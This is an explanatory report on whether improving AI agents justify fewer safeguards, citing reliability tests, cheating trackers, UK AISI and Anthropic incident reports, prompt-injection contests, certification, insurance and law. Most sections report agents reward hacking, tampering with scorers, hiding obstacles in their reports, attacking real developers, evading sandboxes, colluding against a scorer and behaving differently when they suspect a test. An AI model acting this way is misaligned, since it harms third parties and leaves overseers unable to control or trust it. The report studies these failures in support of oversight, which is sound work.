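Prevented deletions are even harder to count. If Replit's agent tries to erase a live table today and the database blocks it, no data is lost and the attempt goes unreported. Reports therefore overrepresent products with weak safeguards and can't be used to measure how much strong ones help. The companies could fill part of this gap by publishing data from their own logs. Replit could report how often its agent tries to change a production database, and Railway could report how many API deletions customers reverse within 48 hours.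 A high number of reversals would be good evidence that the delay was needed, though it would leave out customers who noticed a deletion too late to reverse it, such as after a weekend.

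## Do more capable models need less oversight?

Tests are a better guide than incident reports to whether newer models behave more safely, because the tester knows how often each agent ran. The results matter because a startup that plans to drop a safeguard when the next model arrives is assuming that the model will be safer as well as more capable.

A model's ability, consistency, respect for limits and resistance to manipulation can improve at different speeds. Suppose the online shop's engineer again asks an agent to fix the double billing. An agent with enough ability can find the fault, and a consistent one would succeed again if the engineer repeated the request. An agent that respects limits leaves the live database alone when told to, and one that resists manipulation ignores an attacker's instructions hidden in a customer's complaint.

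### Ability and consistency

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents using 15 models released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on 165 questions from GAIA, which require web searches and work with files, and 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent handles an airline's customer requests. Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made some tools fail.

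One measure of an agent's consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Suppose two agents each complete 80% of their work. If the first always completes the same 80% of tasks, it scores 1. If the second succeeds in four of five attempts at every task, it scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. A startup can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but the second might fail at any task.

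Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same researchers run, calculates an agent's overall reliability by averaging its scores for consistency, how well it handles changed conditions, and how well it identifies answers that are likely to be wrong. The least accurate agent completed 16.7% of its tasks and had an overall reliability of 0.69, while the most accurate completed 80.0% and scored 0.85. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

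The measure can give weak agents high scores because failing every time counts as consistent. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for consistent results, close to the most accurate agent's 0.85. Part of the slow progress in reliability therefore comes from how Rabanser and colleagues define it. But they also found that larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways. That variety makes it harder to write a narrow allowlist, since the agent may need different commands each time.

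Some startups hope to let agents work alone and ask for help when unsure. This works only if agents are less confident about the tasks they get wrong. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after every task, then calculated how often it rated a success higher than a failure. Guessing would score 0.5, and the most accurate agent scored 0.54. Recent models have become better at estimating their overall success rate, but this doesn't help an engineer decide which bug fixes to check.

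The agents' compliance with rules improved much more. Another AI model checked the records of each task for violations, such as skipping an identity check or refunding the wrong amount. It found violations in about a third of the least accurate agent's tasks and 1% of the most accurate agent's. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench, which is a problem for a startup that sells a refund agent.

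The violations that more capable agents still committed were not reliably milder. On a severity scale where 1 means no harm and lower scores mean more harm, an agent that completed 79.0% of its tasks scored 0.47, while one that completed only 27.9% scored 0.73. The stronger agent broke fewer rules, so its score is based on fewer cases.

These tests do not cover the GPT-6 models or Claude Fable 5.2, which may be more consistent. But with a more accurate agent, more failures can reach customers if the startup stops checking its work. Suppose the current agent fails at 10 of 100 tasks and a person catches nine of the failures, so one reaches a customer. If a new agent fails at only three but nobody checks, all three reach customers. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy.

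### Which agents cheat?

In Princeton's own test, some agents working on GAIA went straight to online copies of the answers, and the researchers had to block those sites. This is reward hacking, in which an agent meets the measure of success without properly doing the task.

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of such behaviour that covers 20 models in 25 scenarios resembling ordinary work. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the program that scores it, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

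| Developer | Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

Within Anthropic's and Google's ranges, newer models generally cheated less. Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, and every Gemini 4 model cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, cheated no less than Opus 5.5, and the cheating rates of two Gemini 4 models differed by more than ten percentage points. Flash is Google's name for its faster, cheaper models, so the comparison with Gemini 4 may reflect size as well as age. A startup that changes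 to a cheaper model to save money could lose much of the good behaviour it was relying on.

The results are also uncertain. According to Faisal, the true rate for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it sells private tests to AI developers, including some that it ranks.

An agent that rarely cheats may still report its work dishonestly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", where an agent fails to mention an obstacle that stopped it, such as a missing file. OpenAI disclosed in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the new models did this more often than GPT-6 Astra in two tests, though extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the problem. The shop's engineer might read that the billing fix had passed its tests without learning that half of them never ran.

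An agent tested alone may also behave differently in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

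Rejecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading. After an AI reviewer had rejected one, 34% of agents still cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, the share of agents that cheated again was 70% among those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record. Vaid's instructions made cheating tempting, so the rates in ordinary work are probably lower. But a startup that runs agents in teams should block rejected work and also keep it out of the record that other agents read.

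### Do newer models cheat less, or with worse results?

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published cheating rates from its cybersecurity tests. The models had to break into simulated systems while attacking only permitted targets and following the test's rules. All five models sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the web for solutions or attacking the software that ran the test. An AI monitor searched the records for attempts and may have missed some, so the institute treats the rates as minimums.

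OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. The two newer releases brought little improvement, and they differ from each other by only six runs. Claude Opus 4.7 tried in 9.1% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The institute thinks cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, not just on how capable the model is. This fits Gray Swan's results, where models from the same period differed enormously. A startup cannot assume that the next release will cheat less, even though developers can reduce cheating.

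The models sometimes cheated even when they understood the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them anyway. It also reports the institute's warning that even if the rate of cheating stays constant, the consequences could grow, because more capable models may find cheats that are more harmful and harder to detect. In the earlier expected-loss formula, the probability of harm would stay the same while the resulting loss rose.

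### Claude Mythos 5 on the live internet

Later that month, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, with internet access on and the models' usual cyber safeguards off. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* reports that 17 of these came from Claude Mythos 5, a model Anthropic offers only by invitation. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

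According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, that person rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The institute noted that its test conditions differed from commercial use. The shop's engineer would not ask an agent to hack anything, and a product would normally keep the cyber safeguards on. Still, in this case a developer stopped the malicious code after the model had tried to deceive them.

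AISI then replayed the scenario and published the results in October 2026 in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when researchers asked it separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. The model could evidently recognise the harm, so improving that ability might not have helped.

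Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone therefore cannot establish that they are better behaved, though they may be. Suppose a model attacks in 10% of runs when it treats the situation as real and in 1% when it suspects a test. An older version that suspects a test in 20% of runs would attack in 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2% of them. A newer version that suspects a test in 80% of runs would attack in 2.8%, even though both would behave the same way at the online shop.

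The same doubt applies to Gray Swan's best result. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. A startup could get better evidence from its own agents' ordinary work, where there is no test to recognise. AISI concluded in December 2026 that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor, so reading that evidence may take more effort in future.

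### How Anthropic responded to its own incidents

Anthropic reported similar trouble in tests of its own models. In four earlier incidents described in its assessment, an outside partner's cybersecurity tests mistakenly connected Claude to the open internet, though Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. Its actions are therefore easier to excuse than those of Mythos 5 in the replays, where researchers had told the model that the target was real.

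Anthropic concluded that, besides the faulty setup, the incidents involved "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. The company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused some training and moved teams to security work until they met set criteria, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

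Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated filter that now monitors for agents trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. If the filter flags a tool call, it blocks the call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic searched records of recent internal tests, it found no model that had broken through a properly configured sandbox to reach forbidden systems. But models had exploited several mistakes people had made in configuring the sandboxes, without compromising anything outside.

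On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covered actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the site marked it as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company took about two months to detect and report this.

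Haiku is Anthropic's smallest class of model, so these workarounds are not limited to the most capable ones. Persistence helps an agent get past a broken test, but it is dangerous when the obstacle is a rule. Better models may distinguish these obstacles more reliably. Rather than wait for them, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations as its most immediate protection, even though it knows more than any startup about what its next model will do.

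Disconnecting an agent works only if the agent can't get past the barrier. In July, OpenAI's agents got past theirs and attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the scoring program. A sandbox strong enough for last year's model may have a flaw that this year's model can find. Startups therefore have to maintain containment as models improve, which makes it more expensive than a safeguard they build once.

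### Resistance to manipulation

Gray Swan's ranking changes when it tests for prompt injection. Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant, although they cheated more often than the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. An agent can resist instructions planted by outsiders and still break its owner's rules, or the reverse.

Public contests give a rough idea of progress. In a spring 2025 contest run by Gray Swan (2025) and AISI, 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts to make agents misbehave succeeded, or 3.4%. The Decoder reported that none of the 22 models withstood every attack. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, 157,308 of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, or 2.8%. The models, targets and attackers were all different, so the small drop is a poor measure of how much resistance has improved. The range between models is more useful. In November, the attack success rate ranged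 from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Even if each attempt had only a 0.3% chance of success, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 231 independent tries, and a program could send that many emails to a shop's support address in minutes. Willison worries more about prompt injection than about accidental damage, and progress in models gives less reason to relax about injection than about accidents. None of the 720 attacks on Claude in the commissioned test succeeded, but an attack that worked followed soon afterward.

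Narrow credentials therefore remain necessary even with the most resistant models.

### What people do as they gain experience

Supervision also changes as people get used to their agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code when it still asked before most actions by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%.

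Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concluded that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. This is reasonable, but people who dislike giving an agent so much freedom may have stopped using Claude Code before reaching 750 sessions. The more experienced users may also have set it harder tasks, which would need more correction.

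Most of these interruptions probably had little to do with danger. The most common reason, at 32%, was to correct Claude or supply technical information it lacked, and another 17% came from users who found it slow, stuck or excessive. Interrupting is a good way to stop an agent that has spent ten minutes on the wrong bug, but it would not have saved PocketOS's database, which disappeared within nine seconds.

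Claude also stops on its own more often than people interrupt it. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. Anthropic considers this a useful form of oversight and trains Claude to do it. However, only 11% of Claude's stops were to get approval for an action, while 35% were to offer a choice between approaches. Princeton's results also suggest that an agent that asks more questions on hard tasks may still fail to identify which of its answers are wrong.

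The study provides some support for the bet on better models. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks inside Anthropic doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic inferred that models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. But interventions mostly measure whether the agent needs help with its work, so they provide little evidence about events that happen once in thousands of actions.

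Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls made outside Claude Code by agents that other companies had built on its models. Claude classified the calls and found signs of at least one safeguard in 80% and some human involvement in 73%. These figures are more likely too high than too low, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks but 67% for highly complex ones, where mistakes would be hardest to spot.

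Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take about eight that nobody can undo. A person could read eight requests carefully, so approval is much more practical for these actions than for all 1,000. But they are hard to identify beforehand. PocketOS's agent, for example, mistook the volume it was deleting for a test volume.

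### Which safeguards can a startup drop?

| Safeguard | Has model progress made it less necessary? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts for routine, reversible actions | Yes | Recent agents break fewer rules, and people can undo the mistakes |
| Approval of irreversible actions | No | Agents still fail unpredictably and rarely know which of their answers are wrong |
| Automated review | No | Cheating rates differ widely between models, and a low rate in tests may not carry over to real work |
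| Sandboxes and narrow credentials | No, they matter more | More capable agents can make better use of a gap |
| Separate backups | No | They work whatever the cause of the loss |
| Logs and monitoring | No, they matter more | Agents do not always report what they did |

The first row depends on the others, because without version control and a sandbox, an edit to the billing code might not be routine.

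Logs remain valuable partly because agents have so far not tampered with them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its instructions and deceived someone. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence in any of the 25 cases, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught them all. Future agents may tamper with logs, which is a good reason to store them where the agent cannot change them.

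A startup can check whether a new model is ready for fewer safeguards, but the check takes time. If an event has never occurred in n independent trials, one can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/n. To be that confident that fewer than one action in 20,000 is harmful, the startup would need about 60,000 consecutive harmless actions. At 1,000 actions a day, that takes two months, and somebody has to be able to recognise a harmful action. The old safeguards should stay on throughout. By the time the count is finished, the startup's supplier may have released another model, and the count would have to start again.

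## How do these choices become industry norms?

Few startups can spend two months counting harmless actions before loosening a permission. It is quicker to copy a better-known product, accept what a supplier provides, or wait until a customer, insurer or regulator demands something specific. There is strong evidence that startups inherit their suppliers' models, but much less that public disclosure or insurance has changed anyone's safeguards. Most laws on frontier AI do not apply to firms that rent models from others.

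### Did the coding products copy one another?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor all released automated reviewers within about three months in the spring of 2026. If they were copying one another, their reviewers should share details that the problem does not dictate. OpenAI and Cursor did choose the same name, and both Claude Code and Codex step in when the reviewer blocks three actions in a row. But three is an obvious number, and the firms disagreed about harder questions, such as what the reviewer should see. Anthropic hides the agent's messages and tool results from its reviewer, OpenAI shows them, and Cursor lets its reviewer open project files.

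A shared problem could also explain the timing. Users were approving almost everything, and models good enough to judge commands had only recently become available. Cursor released its reviewer about a month after OpenAI's. That is very little time to design a reviewer and test it on thousands of labelled examples, so Cursor probably started work before OpenAI's release, though that release may have sped it up. Knowing when each firm began would help settle the question, but none is known to have said.

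The firms have not agreed on a default either. Codex still asks a person for approval, so a startup that drops its own approval prompts because "everyone does it" is mistaken. It is also copying only the part that users can see. Codex can ask less often because its commands run in a sandbox, and Claude Code can because a reviewer checks its commands. A startup that builds a refund agent on one of the common frameworks starts with no approval step and neither of those protections unless it adds them.

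### What comes with a rented model

The spread of norms through model suppliers is easier to document. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. Only the frontier laboratories and Chinese developers ran their own models.

A startup that rents a model gets the behaviour the developer trained into it, such as how often it cheats and how well it resists hidden instructions, but not the sandbox or the reviewer from the developer's own products. Renting out models therefore spreads their behaviour much more reliably than it spreads containment.

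Relying on the same few models can also spread a fault to many firms at once. Leon Staufer, who led the index, warned in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that a safety regression in one model "could cascade across hundreds of AI agents". Suppose 100 startups each run 1,000 actions a day on the same model, and an update raises the share of harmful actions from one in 20,000 to one in 10,000. Harmful actions would rise from five a day to ten, although no startup had changed a setting. An improvement would reach all 100 just as quickly. Testing the three main model families also teaches the tester something about most of the market.

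### What the makers of agents disclose

If firms described their safeguards publicly, customers could compare them, and firms with the weakest safeguards might feel pressure to improve. The AI Agent Index is the best available evidence on whether firms publish these descriptions.

The researchers began with 95 candidates. They kept publicly available, general-purpose agents that could pursue a goal with little supervision and use tools to make changes. Each agent also had to attract wide public interest or come from a developer that was prominent or worth at least $1 billion. For each of the 30 that qualified, they filled in 45 fields using public information up to 31 December 2025. They did not test how the agents behaved. A second researcher checked every entry, and the developers had four weeks to send corrections. Only 23% responded, and only four sent substantive comments.

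One field records the agent's autonomy on a five-level scale based on what the user still has to do. The examples here apply the scale to the online shop.

| Level | The user's role | Fixing the double billing |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The engineer makes the decisions and uses the agent for single steps |
| L2 | Collaborator | The engineer and the agent plan and do the work together |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the engineer for advice |
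| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone and asks only for certain approvals |
| L5 | Observer | The agent works alone while the engineer watches |

Most agents covered several levels. Chat assistants were usually at L1 to L3 and browser agents at L4 or L5. Agents for business processes were at L1 or L2 during setup and at L3 to L5 once running. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, require approval by default, but those triggered automatically by data changes can run without it.

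The scale doesn't measure what an agent can access. An L5 agent that works on a copy of the shop's database may be much less dangerous than an L4 agent with access to the live one, especially if the engineer approves its requests without reading them.

Thirteen of the 30 agents had what the researchers call frontier levels of autonomy. According to the AI Agent Index website, developers disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of these: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Of all 30 agents, only these four had their own system cards, documents reporting the developer's tests and the risks it found. A system card for the underlying model is a poor substitute because it cannot cover the tools and permissions another firm adds.

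All four agents with system cards come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so publishing one is at most a norm among the large laboratories. Across all 30 agents, the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%). They found documentation of a sandbox or virtual machine for nine agents.

These gaps do not prove that the safeguards are missing. The researchers wrote "None found" when they found no information and "None" only when they had confirmed that something did not exist. A firm may keep its test results private so that attackers cannot use them, or a small team may have built a good sandbox and never described it. HubSpot reported that an outside company had tried to break into Breeze, but it did not publish the methods or results.

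Full documentation does not prove that safeguards work. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, yet its maker later disclosed that the company had overlooked an eleven-month gap in its filters for dangerous requests. Entries in the index also go out of date quickly. It lists coding agents among those that ask before editing files or running commands, but less than eight months after the index's cutoff, Claude Code had stopped asking by default for most individual and team subscribers.

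There is little sign that publicity has changed firms' behaviour. The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) found that developers described their agents' abilities fully but their safety practices sparingly. The second edition, called the 2025 edition, found the same imbalance, but it used different criteria, so the two cannot show a trend. Neither provides much evidence about ten-person startups. The 2025 edition favours famous or valuable developers and leaves out specialised products such as a refund agent.

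### What enterprise customers ask for

Large customers have more power than researchers because they can refuse to buy. In the index, developers documented at least one compliance standard for 25 of the 30 agents, typically a general security certificate such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001, but cited an AI safety framework for only 15. Business customers often ask for security certificates, so this difference is an indirect sign of their influence. This fits the 2021 survey in which startups that shared data with a large technology company were more likely to have ethical principles.

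But a general security certificate may not cover the most dangerous part of an agent, which is what it can access. A startup could manage its employees' passwords perfectly and still give its agent a key that can delete every customer's records.

AIUC-1 is a newer standard written for agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) developed it as part of a plan to combine certification, audits and insurance. Fortune (2025) reported that the company launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million in funding. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, had been an early Anthropic employee, and Anthropic cofounder Ben Mann was among the investors.

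AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, covers more than 50 safeguards in six areas, according to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the consortium behind it. The consortium's members include JP Morgan, Salesforce and Oracle. An outside party tests the agent every quarter, and firms renew the certificate every year. The process combines simulated attacks on the agent with an audit of the firm's policies and operational controls, according to *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* from BSI, the British certification company that carries out the audit.

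Quarterly testing suits products whose underlying model changes every few months. But if a supplier replaced the model the day after a test, the agent could run on the new model for almost three months before the next test, while its certificate remained valid.

AIUC also has a conflict of interest. It writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. A company that earns money from certificates has a reason to be lenient, much as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis, when the firms they rated paid them. AIUC's founders reply that claims on badly behaved agents would cost the company money. How reassuring this is depends on how much of each claim AIUC itself would have to pay.

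The standard at least gives customers something specific to ask for. But no one yet knows whether certified agents delete fewer databases than uncertified ones, or how many startups have tightened their agents' permissions to get certified.

### Do insurers reward sturdier oversight?

So far, insurers have mostly responded to AI by refusing to cover it. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers as preparing to exclude AI risks. By November, exclusions were spreading through two common types of business policy, general liability and errors and omissions, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). General liability covers injuries and property damage. Errors and omissions covers claims that a firm did its work badly, so it would matter more to the refund startup.

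Many firms may not have noticed that insurers are excluding AI from their policies. Erin Kenneally, who founded a company that sells insurers evidence about AI risk, said insurers were excluding AI faster than they were adding cover for it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). Older policies often did not mention AI, so they might have covered a loss that an agent caused. The law firm Fenwick discusses the change in *The End of 'Silent AI'?*.

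Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects that the wording of exclusions will also cause disputes over coverage. Suppose an agent writes the shop's billing code, an engineer approves it, and the code overcharges customers six months later. The insurer could say the loss arose out of AI, while the shop could blame the engineer's review.

AI agents have created a related problem for cyber insurers, which spent years defining what counts as a hack, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). PocketOS's own agent deleted the company's data with a valid key, so a policy that covered only break-ins by outsiders might not have paid.

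Losing insurance cover gives mainly rich firms a reason to be careful. The earlier startup could lose no more than its $2 million, so backups that cut the yearly chance of a $50 million loss from 2% to 1% would save it only $20,000 a year on average. It had no reason to pay $100,000 a year for them. A firm with $100 million in assets would save $500,000 a year on average and would buy them.

Insurance could correct this, but only if the premium depends on the safeguard. If a policy covered the whole loss and its premium equaled the expected payout, it would cost $1 million a year without the backups and $500,000 with them, so spending $100,000 on backups would save the startup $500,000 in premiums. If the premium were the same either way, insurance would remove even the startup's original $20,000 incentive to add the backups. A firm with $2 million would also be unlikely to buy such a policy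 unless its customers required it, so insurers probably can't influence startups until customers insist on coverage.

Some insurance depends on safeguards. In February 2026 the voice-agent company ElevenLabs announced what it called the first insurance policy specifically for AI agents. *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment* reports that AIUC-1 certification made the policy possible. The startup Harbor wants to monitor all of a company's agents, block dangerous calls and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026). If Harbor has to pay when its monitoring misses something, it has an unusually good reason to measure honestly how often that happens.

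These products reward a certificate or a monitoring system as a whole. No insurer is known to have published a discount for a read-only key or a separate backup. Such a discount would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how often agents delete databases. Kenneally, who sells an alternative, says that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. If that figure is even roughly right, insurers learn little about an agent from their usual security questions.

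Shared models make insurance even harder to price. Insurers can usually rely on most customers not having a bad year at once. If 100 insured startups rent the same model, one faulty update could lead all of them to make claims in the same week.

### Which standards and laws reach a startup?

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| US work on agent standards | Voluntary and unfinished | Any firm that chooses to take part |
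| US guidance on agent incidents | Voluntary | Mainly firms that train or test highly capable agents |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, with duties starting in December 2027 and August 2028 | Firms of any size that provide high-risk systems |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers of the largest models |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Proposals in the US Congress | Mainly frontier developers |

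NIST, the US standards agency, started its work on agents in February 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three parts: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued NIST's series on how agents should prove who they are and get permission to act. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft guide to attacks on agents and ways to limit them, with comments open until 18 December.

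The work on identity could matter most to startups. PocketOS lost its data because a key made for web domains could also delete storage. If hosting companies adopted a standard that gave every agent its own identity and narrow permissions, their customers would get some containment without building it themselves.

Voluntary standards can become hard to avoid. The law firm Pillsbury advised institutions to take part early, before the standards "influence procurement requirements and supervisory actions". Courts might also use them, since a published standard makes it easier to decide what counts as proper care under a negligence rule. This has not yet happened with NIST's work on agents.

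In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA also published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which lists ten voluntary practices, including monitoring agents, keeping evidence, notifying the government, and strengthening containment before restarting an agent. It covers "significant uninstructed actions" by an agent that get around its operator's policies or controls. The deletion at PocketOS would probably qualify, since nobody had asked for it. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but the agencies say they may also apply to firms that deploy them.

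The EU's AI Act is the clearest example of a law on human oversight that can bind a startup. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include some used in education, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. A ten-person startup's agent for fixing billing code would not normally be high-risk, but Article 14 would apply if the same startup sold an agent that rejected job applicants.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), in a version updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. A firm that follows an official EU standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. By October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, was ready,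 so startups still have to work out for themselves what good oversight involves.

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the EU only gave itself more time and left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. With the extra time, a hiring startup that designs for the model it expects in six months could go through two such cycles before Article 14 applies. A customer may then have relied on the product for a year before the startup has to prove that anyone can oversee it.

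California's SB 53 does not apply to the same startup. The law defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties, such as publishing a safety framework. A startup that rents Claude or GPT has not trained such a model, so the law would not cover it, whatever its revenue.

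The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, would have covered only frontier developers with revenue above $50 million, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use revenue only to identify large frontier developers. A laboratory that trained a huge model before its revenue passed $50 million would therefore have some duties under the state laws but none under the draft's rules for frontier developers. The draft could also have overridden three state laws on frontier AI, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

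Part of that draft became the FRONTIER Act. The bill introduced in July required large frontier developers to have independent audits and publish reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The version before Congress in December no longer overrides stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards, while MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

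The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That liability could affect startups indirectly, because a developer that might have to pay for what its model does inside a startup's product has a reason to require sandboxes or keys with limited permissions in its contracts. But most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and none of the three bills has become law.

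The White House has moved faster with frontier AI developers. Hashim and colleagues report that its task force on advanced AI gave them until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A startup that pays to use one of their models may benefit from the auditors' findings, but the auditors will not check the startup's own database permissions.

### What would count as human oversight?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). A firm could try to meet this requirement with permission prompts that people approve by habit. A regulator could also decide that an automated reviewer does not count because it is not a person, even if it catches more mistakes than a person would.

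Suppose the hiring startup's agent proposes 300 rejections a day, and ten are wrong. In one design, a recruiter has to approve every rejection, but clicks through them and notices only two of the mistakes, so eight people are wrongly rejected. In another design, an automated reviewer flags 30 doubtful rejections, including eight of the wrong ones. The recruiter reads those carefully and corrects seven, so three mistakes get through. The second design works better, but no person reads the other 270 rejections before they go out.

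A reasonable legal argument supports the first design. Article 14 concerns how firms design a system, and the recruiter could have stopped any of the rejections. An inspector can easily check that the approval button exists, and a small firm can estimate the cost of compliance in advance. The rejected applicant also has a named person to complain to.

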